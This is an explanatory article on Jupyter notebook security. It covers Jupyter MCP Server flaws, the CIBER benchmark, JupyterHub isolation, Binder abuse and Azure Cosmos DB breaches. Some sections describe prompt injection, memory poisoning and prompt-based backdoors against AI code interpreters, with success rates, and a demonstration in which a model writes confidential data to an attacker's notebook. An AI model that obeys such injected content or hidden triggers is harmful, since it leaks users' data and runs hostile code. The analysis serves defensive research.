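Much of Datalayer's advice concerns who can connect. Datalayer's *Authentication* explains that, since version 1.0.0, clients that use HTTP must present a token unless the user starts the program with `--insecure-mcp-noauth`. With that option, any client that can reach the program can run code on the connected kernel. The page also recommends using long random tokens, replacing them regularly, encrypting connections in production, and keeping tokens out of version control. An earlier checklist, Datalayer's *Security*, tells developers to run Jupyter on localhost only, and recommends private networks and audit logging for production.

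These measures keep other people away from the tool but do not limit what the model does through it. Datalayer also recommends running Jupyter MCP Server in a container with a read-only file system and minimal privileges. The container restricts only the server, which passes the model's code to the kernel to run. If that kernel is on Ana's laptop, the code runs outside the container.

The `--sandbox-variant` option keeps the notebook where it is but runs the cells somewhere else, such as in a Docker container or a hosted sandbox. That protects Ana's files and keys, but the model loses access to the loaded data, installed packages and live variables that made her want the connection. A compromise is to run the whole Jupyter Server under a separate account or in a container, with only the files the project needs.

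### When the notebook was no longer Ana's

In July 2026 Pluto Security reported two flaws in Jupyter MCP Server's access controls. The program's main address required a token and rejected requests from unfamiliar websites. Datalayer had later added two management routes without those checks, one to connect the program to a different Jupyter server and one to stop it.

The missing token check, CVE-2026-77318, let anyone who could reach the program over the network choose which Jupyter server the assistant worked on. The missing website check, CVE-2026-77359, let a malicious website do the same if Ana visited it while the program was running.

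Pluto Security demonstrated the consequences with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one demonstration, the model saved a summary of confidential customer data to an attacker-controlled notebook, and the tool reported success. In another, it read a false figure from a lookalike notebook and later wrote it into the real one. Unsurprisingly, the model did not notice the switch, since the tools kept their names and nothing in its context had changed.

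The finders demonstrated these attacks themselves and did not report any on real users. The flaws affected the standalone program running over HTTP. Datalayer released a fix, version 1.0.3, on 11 July, five days after the report. The fix puts one check in front of all the extra routes. The management routes now accept only requests addressed to the local machine, and those that change anything also require the token.

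The case weakens the argument that the user can watch what the assistant does. Ana's view of her notebook would have stayed accurate, but it would not have shown the assistant's cells, which would have gone somewhere else.

### CIBER: how often do attacks on interpreters succeed?

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a benchmark published in February, measured how often attackers could get a model with a code interpreter to do something harmful. It covers more kinds of attack than CIRCLE, an earlier benchmark of attempts to exhaust an interpreter's resources. *CIBER* did not test Jupyter MCP Server, but one of its two interpreters is similar to Ana's setup.

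OpenInterpreter is a popular open-source program that gives a model direct, unfiltered access to the system's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden constructs before running it in a sandbox. For the benchmark, the researchers ran both inside Docker containers, where a successful attack could do no real damage.

The researchers paired OpenInterpreter with three OpenAI models and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small models trained for it. As a control, they also ran one of the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on OpenCodeInterpreter. They took 25 risky tasks from an existing dataset called RedCode, such as reading sensitive files or damaging the operating system, and delivered them by four methods:

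- Direct prompt injection puts the harmful request in the user's message.
- Indirect prompt injection tampers with the code the interpreter is about to run or with the results it returns to the model.
- Memory poisoning gives the model a forged conversation in which it had already carried out such requests.
- A prompt-based backdoor hides a rule in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, that a particular word triggers.

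Each task came in three forms: an instruction in plain language, a step-by-step description of the code, and the code itself. There were 57,000 trials, 30 for each combination, with the control tested only on plain-language instructions. After each trial, a program checked the container for the harm, for instance by comparing files or listing processes. This is a sound choice because a model can refuse in words after its code has already run.

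The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with plain-language instructions.

| Interpreter and model | Direct | Indirect | Memory | Backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5 | 69.6 | 87.1 | 28.5 | 63.2 |
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-4o | 70.3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 59.3 | 69.3 |
| OpenInterpreter, GPT-5-mini | 56.3 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 13B | 55.3 | 78.8 | 74.0 | 2.4 | 52.6 |
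| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 7B | 54.3 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 50.4 | 79.1 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 62.0 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 38.0 | 60.0 |

Attacks succeeded about half the time or more in nearly every configuration. GPT-5-mini resisted best, mostly because it refused in 22.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same interpreter. Across the six main pairings, attacks phrased as step-by-step descriptions succeeded 62.5% of the time, plain instructions 55.6% and ready-made code 48.4%. Ba and colleagues suggest that a model given a description writes its own version of the code, which a scanner looking for known patterns is more likely to miss.

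Ba and colleagues also conclude that a secure interpreter design provides a "safety floor", but their data support this only weakly. The fair comparison is GPT-3.5-Turbo on both interpreters, where the average falls only from 63.2% to 60.0%. OpenCodeInterpreter did much better against memory poisoning and somewhat better against direct injection, but worse against the other two methods. Its small models look safer than GPT-4o largely because they ignored the backdoor rule, which the researchers attribute to the models' inability to follow complex instructions. Without the backdoor trials, the gap between GPT-4o and the 7B model shrinks from about 18 points to about 4.

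The indirect-injection figures for the two interpreters are not comparable either. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's code with their own, so the model could not refuse, and the result measures only whether the sandbox and scanner stopped that code. On OpenInterpreter, they put the hostile content in the results the model read, and the model had to write the harmful code itself. Ana faces this second kind of attack from a customer's comment, and it succeeded in 58% to 70% of trials.

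Her real risk per comment is probably lower, because the researchers controlled the whole result the model saw, whereas each comment sits among hundreds of others. Memory poisoning and the backdoor require access to the conversation history or the system prompt, which someone who only sends her data would not have.

Some of the tasks are also things a user might legitimately want, such as listing the files in a folder, and a model that complies when the user asks directly hasn't obviously failed. Ba and colleagues describe such operations as harmless in themselves and malicious only in context, and the models resisted them least. The newest model in the study, GPT-5-mini, is well behind those that people now connect to their notebooks, so the exact rates are out of date. The researchers add that they tested only known types of attack.

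They propose three defences but did not test them: a separate model that screens the intent of each request, digital signatures on the conversation history, and a rule that data from tools can't become executable code without a safeguard such as human approval. Signing the history resembles notebook signing and would expose a forged conversation, but not a hostile comment in a genuine file. The approval rule would guard against such a comment. For Ana, it would mean reading each cell before it runs, including the code that `execute_code` would otherwise send to the kernel without showing it in her notebook.

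## JupyterHub: separating the users of a shared deployment

JupyterHub starts a separate Jupyter Server for each member of a group, on machines that the group shares. A university can run it for a course so that students need only a browser and a login. Jupyter's developers call these single-user servers because each has one owner.

Suppose Ana and Marco take the same course. Marco may run any code he likes, since that is the purpose of the service, but his code should not reach Ana's files or her kernels.

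### The hub, the proxy and the spawner

JupyterHub's *Technical Overview* divides the software into the hub, the proxy and the single-user servers. The hub manages accounts and logins. The proxy receives every request from outside and forwards it to the hub or a single-user server. The hub starts those servers through a spawner, a component that each site can choose.

When Ana logs in at `https://jupyter.example.org`, this happens:

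1. The proxy forwards her request to the hub, which sits at the path `/hub`.
2. The hub gives her login details to an authenticator, which returns her username if they are valid. The default authenticator uses the accounts on the machine itself. Others accept a GitHub account or the university's single sign-on.
3. The spawner starts Ana's single-user server, and the hub tells the proxy to send it every request whose path begins with `/user/ana/`.
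4. The hub stores a cookie in her browser and redirects her to that path.
5. Her server has no cookie from her yet, so it sends her browser back to the hub to find out who she is. The two use OAuth, a standard way for one site to confirm a login to another. The server then stores a cookie of its own.

The proxy only routes requests, and each single-user server does its own access check. If Marco enters the address of Ana's server, the proxy forwards his request, and her server rejects it after the hub identifies him.

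JupyterHub's developers write in a guide for administrators that the spawner or the notebook server does most of what people attribute to JupyterHub. Two universities that both run JupyterHub may therefore separate their students very differently.

### Semi-trusted users

The developers designed JupyterHub for "modestly sized groups" of semi-trusted users. Its default configuration is not suitable for untrusted users, according to JupyterHub's *Security Overview*, and an administrator who wants to serve them has to do considerably more work.

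The overview doesn't define "semi-trusted". Min RK came closest to defining it when he answered an administrator's questions in the forum thread *Interpreting the Security Docs*. He wrote that the attacks that the default configuration leaves open take effort, malice and some trickery, so the default may be acceptable for a site that can rely on enforcing its policies after the fact. A university can do this because it knows who Marco is and can discipline him, but a free public service has no similar power over anonymous users, even if most of them behave well.

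Separating Ana from Marco involves two largely independent problems. On the machine, Marco's processes must not be able to read Ana's files or interfere with her processes. In the browser, a page from Marco's server must not be able to use her login. If his page can send code to her kernel through her browser, the kernel will run it as Ana, even if their servers run on separate physical computers. Even perfect separation in the browser does not protect her files if Marco's Python code can open her home directory.

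### Separation on the machine

The spawner determines most of what users share on the machine. These are the common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What separates Ana from Marco | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| System accounts (the default) | File permissions and ownership of processes | The operating-system kernel, installed programs, the temporary folder `/tmp`, the machine's internal network |
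| The Littlest JupyterHub | The same, with closed home directories and a private `/tmp` for each user | The operating-system kernel, installed programs, the machine's internal network |
| A container per user | Separate views of files and network | The operating-system kernel, and often a network between the containers |
| Kubernetes pods with network policies | The same as containers, with rules about who can connect to whom | The operating-system kernel, if both pods are on one machine, and the software that controls the cluster |

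The default spawner starts each user's server on the hub's own machine under that user's system username. Linux then protects users from one another as it would any people with accounts on the same computer. This works well if the permissions are right, but some Linux systems have created home directories that every account can read, so an administrator should check the home directories' permissions.

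The Littlest JupyterHub is a ready-made version of JupyterHub for a single machine. According to its *Security Considerations*, it creates a Unix account for each user the first time their server starts, and blocks accounts outside the home directory's group from accessing that directory. It also adds the prefix `jupyter-` to each username. Without the prefix, someone who signed up as `root` could gain full control of the machine.

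The Littlest JupyterHub also uses systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The `PrivateTmp` feature of systemd gives each user a temporary folder that other users can't see. Many programmers have their software write to `/tmp` without much thought about who else can read it, and The Littlest JupyterHub's developers call the usual shared folder a consistent source of security issues.

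Administrators are the weak point of this arrangement because they can run any command as root without a password. Anyone who steals one administrator's JupyterHub login therefore controls the whole machine and everyone's work on it. Deleting a user in JupyterHub leaves their Unix account in place, so a former student may keep some access until an administrator removes the account by hand. The developers describe the software as beta and advise against using it where security is critical.

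If each user has a separate container and Ana's home directory does not appear in Marco's, a wrongly set permission on the directory no longer exposes it to him. But he could still attack the operating-system kernel that both containers share.

Larger sites use Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on one machine. By default, Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other. An administrator can restrict this with network policies, for example by allowing only the hub and the proxy to connect to a user's pod. A policy has an effect only if the cluster's networking software enforces it, so the policy is worth testing from inside a notebook.

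Kubernetes also gives Marco new things to attack. He might get at the cluster's own control interface, and through it at every pod. Zero to JupyterHub, the project's guide to running JupyterHub on Kubernetes, describes several defaults that prevent this:

- User servers do not receive credentials for the control interface. With them, Zero to JupyterHub warns, users could give themselves more privileges, read other people's work or mine bitcoin.
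- The installation includes minimal rules for role-based access control, the system that limits what each component of the cluster may do. If an administrator disables role-based access control, every pod has the equivalent of root access to the cluster and all its machines, according to Zero to JupyterHub.
- Since version 0.6, user servers cannot reach the cloud provider's metadata address. Programs on a cloud machine can ask this address for information about the machine, which may include credentials powerful enough to take over the cluster.

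A site can turn off any of these four arrangements with a line or two of configuration, and some sites have legitimate reasons to. None of them gives Ana her own operating-system kernel. To give her one, a site would have to run her server in a virtual machine or put gVisor between her code and the host.

### Listening to another user's kernel

On a machine with several users, JupyterHub's internal traffic is also exposed, because the proxy, the hub and the single-user servers communicate without encryption by default. Setting `internal_ssl` to true encrypts this traffic if the spawner can use the certificates the hub generates.

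That setting does not cover the connections between a single-user server and its kernels. By default these are TCP network sockets, and any account on the same machine can connect to them. Marco cannot make Ana's kernel run code this way, because he lacks the secret key for signing messages, but he can read what the kernel broadcasts, including her outputs.

The remedy is one line in the configuration of the single-user servers:

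```python
c.KernelManager.transport = "ipc"
```

The server and the kernel then communicate through socket files, which have ordinary Unix permissions, so only their owner can use them. Containers with separate networks largely avoid the problem, since Marco's container has no route to the internal addresses of Ana's container.

### One domain, two servers

Browsers protect sites from one another through the same-origin policy, which lets a script read pages from its own origin but not from any other. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port. The policy stops a page in one tab from reading Ana's email in another, even though she is logged in to her mail in the same browser.

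The path is not part of the origin. By default JupyterHub puts every user on one host name and separates them only by path, so the browser regards these two addresses as one site:

```
https://jupyter.example.org/user/ana/
https://jupyter.example.org/user/marco/
```

Min RK describes how one user could exploit this. Applied to Ana and Marco, it goes as follows:

1. Marco puts a page containing a script on his own server and sends Ana a link to it.
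2. Ana, who is logged in to her own server, clicks the link, and the script runs in her browser.
3. The script sends requests to Ana's server. Her browser attaches her cookies automatically.
4. Ana's server receives a valid login. The browser lets the script read the replies, because they come from its own origin.

If every step succeeds, the script can send code to her kernel, as a hostile script in a saved output could. Marco never learns her password and doesn't have to break the isolation between their accounts or containers.

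Her server cannot reliably recognise the trick. Browsers usually send the address of the requesting page in the `Referer` header, but a page can change the path in it to any other path on its own origin. A script on an unrelated website would be much less dangerous, since it could not read the replies or the value that Jupyter requires as protection against forged requests.

The attack works only if Ana opens something of Marco's. Min RK stresses that putting everyone on one domain otherwise gives him no extra way to access her server. An administrator who tries to open another student's server and gets an error therefore hasn't shown that the site is safe.

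### Why Marco must not control his own server

Normally the attack fails when Ana clicks the link, because Marco's server shows its pages only to Marco. The check that protects Ana therefore runs in Marco's own server, and he can remove it if he can change that program.

JupyterHub's developers accordingly list several things that users must not be able to modify:

- the Python packages in the environment that runs the single-user server, since an added package could change how the server handles logins;
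- any folder that comes before the real server program's folder on the `PATH`, the list of places where the system looks for programs, since a program with the same name there might start instead;
- the server's environment variables, including `PATH` itself and `PYTHONPATH`, which tells Python where to look for code;
- the server's configuration files, which are normally in the folder `.jupyter` in the user's home directory;
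- the choice of container image, the packaged file system from which a container starts. Users who can choose any image can replace the server entirely.

Some of these need explicit settings. Marco can write to his own home directory, and therefore to `.jupyter`, so permissions alone do not help. Instead, the administrator tells JupyterHub to ignore configuration files that users own:

```python
c.Spawner.disable_user_config = True
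```

The spawner should also not run shell configuration files before it starts the server, because users own these files and can use them to change `PATH`. For machines with system accounts, the developers suggest installing the server in a Python environment owned by root, so that students can use packages but not add them.

Students can still install whatever they want in the environment that runs their kernels. The kernel and the server can use different Python environments. A package in the kernel's environment runs only when the kernel loads it, and Marco can already run any code there. The package doesn't become part of the server, so it doesn't affect which pages the server shows or to whom. JupyterHub's developers conclude that extra kernel packages add no risk to the web application's security.

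An administrator can also give Marco too much freedom by installing the wrong extension. Jupyter Server Proxy, for instance, lets people reach other web applications through their Jupyter Server. A participant in the forum thread pointed out that students could run such an application from their own environment without touching anything on the list above. Min RK agreed that such extensions let users bypass some of the protections. He added that an empty `host_allowlist` setting stops Jupyter Server Proxy from forwarding to arbitrary ports.

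With everything locked down, he knew of no way, as of version 4.1.5, for users without these permissions to attack one another on a single domain, but he would be "surprised if it truly cannot be done" by determined people.

### Links, sharing and other services

Ana can also end up on Marco's pages even if he changes nothing, because some JupyterHub features are meant to give users access to one another's servers.

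A Jupyter link can include a login token, so an administrator can let someone in without a login form. Before JupyterHub 5.0, single-user servers accepted such links by default and remembered the token for later requests. Marco could therefore send Ana a link containing his own token, which would log her in to his server, where she would see whatever he had put there. Version 4.1 added an option to refuse these tokens, and version 5.0, released in May 2024, refuses them unless the site sets `JUPYTERHUB_ALLOW_TOKEN_IN_URL=1`.

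The same release introduced user-initiated sharing, which lets Ana give a classmate access to her running server. Sharing is off by default. When enabled, it lets users serve each other files by design, so JupyterHub's developers consider it unsuitable for untrusted users unless each has a separate domain.

Other programs on the same domain can cause the same problem. For example, a course might add a gallery that displays students' notebooks as web pages. If the gallery shows their HTML without sanitising or sandboxing it, a script in Marco's notebook runs on the same domain as Ana's server.

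### Partial defences on a single domain

JupyterHub gives each server's path a separate token to protect against forged requests and stores it in a cookie. A script on a page from Marco's server should not have access to the token for Ana's server. But a page can open another page from the same origin in a pop-up window and read its contents, so without further measures Marco's script may be able to obtain Ana's token.

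A site can restrict such tricks with a content-security policy, a header in which a server tells the browser what a page may do and who may embed it. Single-user servers send this one by default:

```
frame-ancestors 'none'
```

It stops other pages from embedding Ana's page in a frame, where a script could read it. It does not stop pop-ups. A stricter version does:

```
frame-ancestors 'none'; sandbox allow-same-origin allow-scripts
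```

JupyterHub does not use the stricter policy by default because it also disables useful functions, such as opening a file in a new tab and the menu item for the JupyterHub control panel. The strictest sandbox would cut pages off from their own origin, and JupyterLab cannot work under it.

The stricter policy also works only if Marco cannot modify his server. To block a pop-up, the browser must receive the policy in a header sent with the page that tries to open it, and here Marco's server sends that page.

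### A domain for each user

JupyterHub can instead give every user a separate host name:

```python
c.JupyterHub.subdomain_host = "https://jupyter.example.org"
```

Ana's server is then at `https://ana.jupyter.example.org` and Marco's is at `https://marco.jupyter.example.org`, so the browser treats them as different origins. If Ana opens Marco's page, its script can still try to send requests to her server, but it cannot read the replies, read the contents of a pop-up showing her notebook, or obtain her token. The browser enforces these limits, so Marco cannot change them by tampering with his own server.

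JupyterHub's developers write that "subdomains are the only way to reliably isolate user servers from each other." Without subdomains, they make no guarantees about protecting users from one another.

Some sites don't use per-user subdomains because they require a wildcard DNS record, which directs every name under `jupyter.example.org` to the same machine, and usually a wildcard certificate so that browsers accept encrypted connections to all those names. Many universities' central IT departments do not provide these. A small department that wants JupyterHub running by the start of term can set up the single-domain version without either. Unusual usernames could also cause trouble until version 5.0, which introduced a more reliable scheme for turning usernames into host names.

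Subdomains leave one gap, which allows a technique called cookie tossing. A page on `marco.jupyter.example.org` can set a cookie for the whole of `jupyter.example.org`, and the browser will then send it to Ana's server as well. The server receives the cookie's name and value but no information about who set it.

Domain-locked cookies close the gap because the browser sends them only to the exact host that set them. JupyterHub has supported them since version 4.1 through the setting `cookie_host_prefix_enabled`. They require HTTPS and apply to every path on a host, so on a single domain, Ana's browser would send all her JupyterHub cookies to Marco's server whenever she visited it. The developers recommend them only with subdomains, so sites without subdomains cannot sensibly use this defence either.

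For the same reason, they advise against putting JupyterHub on a subdomain of a sensitive site. A student's page on `jupyter.university.example` could set cookies for the university's main site. GitHub moved its users' pages from `github.com` to `github.io` to avoid this kind of interference.

### CVE-2024-28233

In March 2024 the project disclosed a flaw that affected the single-domain design. GitHub's *Cross site scripting (XSS) in JupyterHub via Self-XSS leveraged by Cookie Tossing* (2024) lists two affected configurations. One is any deployment with a single origin, which is the default. The other is a deployment where users control applications on subdomains, or neighbouring subdomains, of the hub or a single-user server.

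"Self-XSS" means a script that an attacker can normally run only in their own session. The attacker could make such a script run in the victim's session by setting cookies in the victim's browser. The victim only had to visit a malicious page. The attacker then had full access to the victim's server and the JupyterHub API, and could copy every file, create an access token or install an extension as a back door.

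Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of security advisories, records a severity of 8.1 out of 10. The score reflects a simple attack that works over the network, requires no account, and seriously affects the confidentiality and integrity of data. The attack also requires some action by the victim, which lowers the score.

JupyterHub relied on cookies to recognise its users, but other pages on the same domain or a neighbouring one could set cookies of their own, which broke the separation between users. Version 4.1.0, released on 20 March 2024, fixed this, and sites had to install it both on the hub and in the environment of the users' servers. The advisory also recommended enabling subdomains and domain-locked cookies. For sites still on older versions, the advice was to use subdomains and a domain that JupyterHub shared with no other service.

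It was hard to tighten the checks without breaking legitimate requests. JupyterHub's *Changelog* lists five more releases in the next fifteen days, all of which adjusted the protection against forged requests. One fixed a conflict with extensions such as Jupyter Server Proxy, and another fixed a problem for users with several named servers.

The new protection wrongly treated some requests from other websites as requests from JupyterHub's own pages, according to GitHub's *JupyterHub has cross-origin form POSTs bypass XSRF (CWE-352)* (2026). The flaw affected web forms but not the API. An attacker could make a victim's server start, which is only a nuisance. An attacker who was a user of the same JupyterHub with permission to share could also make the victim accept access to the attacker's server. This is more serious when the deployment uses a single domain, because it gets the victim past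 the check that normally keeps them off the attacker's pages. Version 5.4.5 fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-40864) in April 2026.

In August, JupyterHub 5.5.1 fixed a high-severity flaw in user-initiated sharing. According to the project's announcement, the flaw does not affect sites that have not enabled sharing. Administrators who never enabled sharing and gave each user a subdomain have therefore avoided many of JupyterHub's security problems since 2024, but their sites still need regular updates.

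### mybinder.org: strangers without accounts

The Jupyter community also runs Binder, which turns a public code repository into a working notebook environment for anyone who clicks a link, without a login. A scientist can put the link in a paper so that readers can quickly rerun the analysis. The *Site Reliability Guide for mybinder.org* describes the public service as a federation of deployments that volunteers operate on donated computing resources.

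When someone clicks a link, Binder checks whether it already has a container image for the current version of the repository and builds one if not. It copies the image to one of its machines and starts a pod from it. Pods on the same machine normally share its operating-system kernel, although Binder's *Usage guidelines* call this pod a virtual machine.

Binder thus allows what JupyterHub's developers tell administrators to forbid. A stranger writes the repository that determines the image, and another stranger runs code in it. There is no university to discipline either of them. Binder deals with this mainly by limiting what a session can do and keeping nothing afterwards:

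| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Memory | 1 GB guaranteed, 2 GB at most, after which the kernel restarts |
| Inactivity | The session ends after about 10 minutes |
| Length of a session | Up to six hours as an aim, or one hour of processor time for heavy computation |
| Users of one repository | 100 at a time, unless the team agrees to more |
| Outgoing traffic | About 1 megabit per second for each session |
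| Storage | None after the session ends |

The limits on memory and processor time keep down the cost of a free service, but Binder's team says several of its restrictions also protect against abuse. Low bandwidth makes a session nearly useless for flooding another website with traffic, and the lack of permanent storage prevents anyone from using the service to host malware. The team restricts launches from most cloud providers, where attackers could automate them, and bans malicious repositories when someone reports them.

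The most common temptation is to mine cryptocurrency, which earns users money from electricity that someone else pays for. Binder runs software that detects and stops mining programs. In the forum thread *Bitcoin mining (abuse/security)*, an operator, apparently of mybinder.org, wrote that blocking the addresses of known mining pools seemed to keep miners away, and that the small amount of computing power available also helped. Attempts mostly followed a burst of publicity and were easy to spot because dozens of similar pods appeared at once.

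Requiring a login does not always keep miners out. The person who started that thread ran a service with accounts and paid plans, and found customers signing up with credit cards, probably stolen, to mine on its graphics processors. Pangeo, a community of geoscientists, had more trouble with its public Binder service. In the thread *A few weeks ago we started seeing these notices from Google CLoud*, it reproduced a warning from Google that someone might have compromised its cloud project for mining, and it eventually shut the service down.

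The Binder team may temporarily ban repositories that cause sudden surges of traffic, use a lot of processor time or send out a lot of data. It documents each ban publicly and leaves the record open until it lifts the ban. The team keeps visitors' IP addresses for 30 days to investigate abuse and deletes all other session data.

An attacker who got into another visitor's Binder session would usually find only a copy of a public repository and whatever the visitor had typed in the past hour, as long as the visitor hadn't brought in anything valuable. Binder's team tells people not to use passwords, private data or keys for other services in a session, and strongly discourages pushing work back to GitHub from one because that requires entering a credential. A group that needs private data can install BinderHub, the software behind Binder, on its own machines and decide who gets access.

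## Azure Cosmos DB notebooks: two flaws in tenant separation

A JupyterHub administrator can choose how to separate one user from another. When a cloud provider builds notebooks into its own product, the provider makes that choice for all its customers, who usually cannot inspect the result. Microsoft built notebooks into Azure Cosmos DB, a database service that many companies share. Security researchers found one flaw in 2021 and another in 2022, both of which let outsiders into customers' notebooks. The 2021 flaw also exposed the databases.

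### A kernel next to the database

Programs use an access key to get data from Cosmos DB. Each account has a primary key that allows reading, changing and deleting everything in the account. *ChaosDB explained*, by Wiz, the security company that found the 2021 flaw, compares this key to the root password of a traditional database.

Microsoft first offered notebooks in May 2019 (*Azure Cosmos DB notebook experience*, 2019). The main attraction was convenience. Customers could query their data from the browser with no configuration and install any package they needed, according to the launch post, *Analyze and visualize your data with Azure Cosmos DB notebooks*. To make this possible, Microsoft put the account's credentials in environment variables in the customer's notebook container, where any code in the kernel could read them. That was harmless as long as only the customer's own code ran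 there.

At launch, customers had to turn notebooks on. From February 2021, Microsoft turned them on for every new account, according to *ChaosDB*, Wiz's first announcement of the flaw. If a customer didn't use them within three days, Microsoft turned them off again. A company that didn't know about notebooks could therefore have had an exposed key for three days.

Microsoft later described the notebooks as a preview, which normally means a feature is unfinished, but InfoQ's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Jupyter Notebooks Support for Cosmos DB* (2019) had reported their full release two years earlier.

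### ChaosDB: from one notebook to other customers' keys

In August 2021, Wiz researchers Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik opened a notebook in their own Cosmos DB account. The important question was which other systems their code could reach from there.

Microsoft ran the Python kernel and the terminal under an account with limited rights, and used firewall rules to block the container from several internal addresses, including the cloud's metadata address, which Zero to JupyterHub also blocks for its users' servers. But the notebooks also offered a C# kernel, which ran as root. The firewall rules were inside the container, so anyone with root access there could remove them.

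With the rules gone, the container could connect to services meant for its host machine. One of these, WireServer, supplies each virtual machine in Azure with its configuration. The researchers expected two cryptographic keys from it and received 25 certificates with their private keys. A program uses such a certificate to prove its identity or decrypt data. Some of the certificates belonged to the Cosmos DB service.

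One of the 25 certificates gave access to Service Fabric, the Microsoft system that ran the containers across a cluster of machines. Service Fabric's list of running applications included more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, most of which belonged to other customers, along with their encrypted secrets. Another certificate could decrypt those secrets because Microsoft had encrypted all customers' secrets with the same key.

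The researchers could now obtain three things for any customer in the cluster:

- the primary key, which opened the customer's database from anywhere on the internet unless network rules prevented it;
- the login token for the customer's Jupyter notebook, which would let them run code in that customer's environment;
- the password for the storage that held the customer's saved notebooks.

The researchers found more than 100 Service Fabric installations that they could reach over the internet, and the cluster certificate also let them log in to installations in several regions.

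The researchers did not break out of the container. Wiz's *Case Study*, a later analysis of the causes, says the C# code gained root on the host, but the detailed walkthrough describes root only inside the container. The researchers didn't need a flaw in the operating-system kernel, because the services around the container answered their requests, although *Case Study* notes that a container inside a virtual machine might seem like strong isolation.

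### How many customers ChaosDB exposed

Microsoft never published the number of affected customers. Its *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) refers only to a "subset" of the customers who had notebooks enabled, and CyberScoop's *Microsoft Azure vulnerability exposed thousands of cloud databases* reports that the company declined to say how many it had notified. The available figures measure different things and come mostly from Wiz, including one in BusinessLive's *Thousands of clients of Microsoft’s cloud were exposed to attack* (2021).

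| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | Cosmos DB instances in one regional cluster | Wiz, from the cluster's own list |
| More than 3,300 | Customers exposed to the flaw | Wiz, reported by BusinessLive |
| Several thousand | Customers affected | Microsoft's security team, according to Wiz |
| Over 30% | Cosmos DB customers whom Microsoft notified | Wiz |

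Microsoft notified customers who were using notebooks, or had created an account, between 7 and 13 August, when Wiz's researchers were active. This is a reasonable way to identify customers whose keys Wiz could have seen, but it leaves out anyone whose key an earlier intruder might have taken. Wiz argued that the flaw had been open for months and possibly years, so every account that had used notebooks, or that dated from February 2021 or later, was potentially at risk.

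### Two days to disable, longer to repair

Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August. By 14 August, its researchers saw that Microsoft had disabled notebooks for all customers, and they praised the quick response. Microsoft paid them $40,000.

Disabling the notebooks did not invalidate keys that someone had already copied. Menn (2021) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Microsoft warns thousands of cloud customers of exposed databases*, that Microsoft couldn't change the keys itself, so it emailed thousands of customers on 26 August to tell them to create new ones. A stolen key could therefore have worked for the two weeks between the report of the flaw to Microsoft and the email, and after that until its owner replaced it.

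Replacing a key breaks every application that still uses the old one. Wiz's second *ChaosDB* post therefore advised customers to move their applications to the account's secondary key, which the flaw had not exposed, before regenerating the primary one. Firewalls often did not protect customers, because many had allowed connections from all of Azure's data centres so that other Azure services would work. Any attacker with an Azure account could connect from there too.

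### Was anyone harmed?

Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer and formerly a technology chief in Microsoft's cloud security group, told Menn that the flaw was "the worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine". Microsoft wrote that it could "potentially" let one user reach another customer's resources. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described it in *Microsoft Azure Cosmos DB Guidance* (2021) as a misconfiguration that may have exposed customer data, and urged the customers concerned to replace their keys.

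Microsoft says that nobody, including the researchers, accessed customer data. Wiz says it gained "complete unrestricted access" to thousands of customers' databases. Both can be true if the researchers collected keys without using them to read anyone's data, but it is unclear from Wiz's wording whether that is what happened.

The evidence against earlier misuse is Microsoft's search of its own logs, which found no unauthorised access beyond the researchers' activity. Microsoft did not say how far back the logs went. Someone who had copied a key could also have used it later and looked like a legitimate client. Microsoft therefore suggested that customers with diagnostic logging turned on check their own records for unfamiliar IP addresses, but customers without it had little to check.

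Wiz has the better case on severity. A flaw that gives an attacker the master key to a company's database is very serious even if nobody exploited it, and the customers had done nothing to cause it.

### CosMiss: a workspace without a login

When Microsoft brought notebooks back, only customers enrolled in a preview could use them. According to Microsoft, each notebook now ran in a temporary workspace that the service removed after 20 idle minutes, and customers could use notebooks for at most an hour a day. To keep their work, they had to download it or connect a GitHub repository.

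Each workspace had a random identifier, the `forwardingId`, which appeared in the web address of every request to it. The server was also supposed to check a login token. On 12 August 2022, Microsoft changed a backend interface and the check stopped working. Orca Security found that anyone who knew a workspace's identifier could list, read and overwrite its notebooks without logging in.

Orca and Microsoft agree that Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Orca named CosMiss, by making the server again require a token with each request. Orca says it reported the flaw on 3 October and that the fix came within two days, while Microsoft (2022) says it finished the worldwide fix on 6 October, two days after the report. The flaw was therefore open for about eight weeks.

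#### Could someone have guessed the identifier?

Microsoft argued that an attacker would have had to guess a random 128-bit number while the workspace was still open. Orca identified the format as UUIDv4, in which six of the 128 bits are fixed, leaving 2^122 possibilities, or about 5 × 10^36. An attacker who tried a billion identifiers a second for an hour while 1,000 workspaces were open would have had less than a one in 10^21 chance of guessing any of them.

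An attacker could still have learned an identifier another way. Orca knew of no way to obtain one except by opening the notebook as a logged-in user, but pointed out that Microsoft's documentation did not describe the identifier as a secret, so users had no reason to hide it. People paste web addresses into messages and include them in screenshots. Ratan Tipirneni, chief executive of the security company Tigera, suggested in SC Media's *‘CosMiss’ vulnerability affecting Microsoft Azure Cosmos DB could give attacker RCE privileges* that an angry former employee might have used the flaw. That person would have needed an identifier less than an hour old, so this scenario is unlikely.

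Microsoft searched its logs for the whole period and found no sign of brute-force guessing, which could not have worked anyway. The search would have missed someone who already had an identifier, because they would have sent only a few ordinary-looking requests.

#### Could an attacker run code?

Orca said the flaw it found let an attacker run code in the notebook's container. Microsoft said the flaw "did not give the ability to execute notebooks" or access data in the Cosmos DB account.

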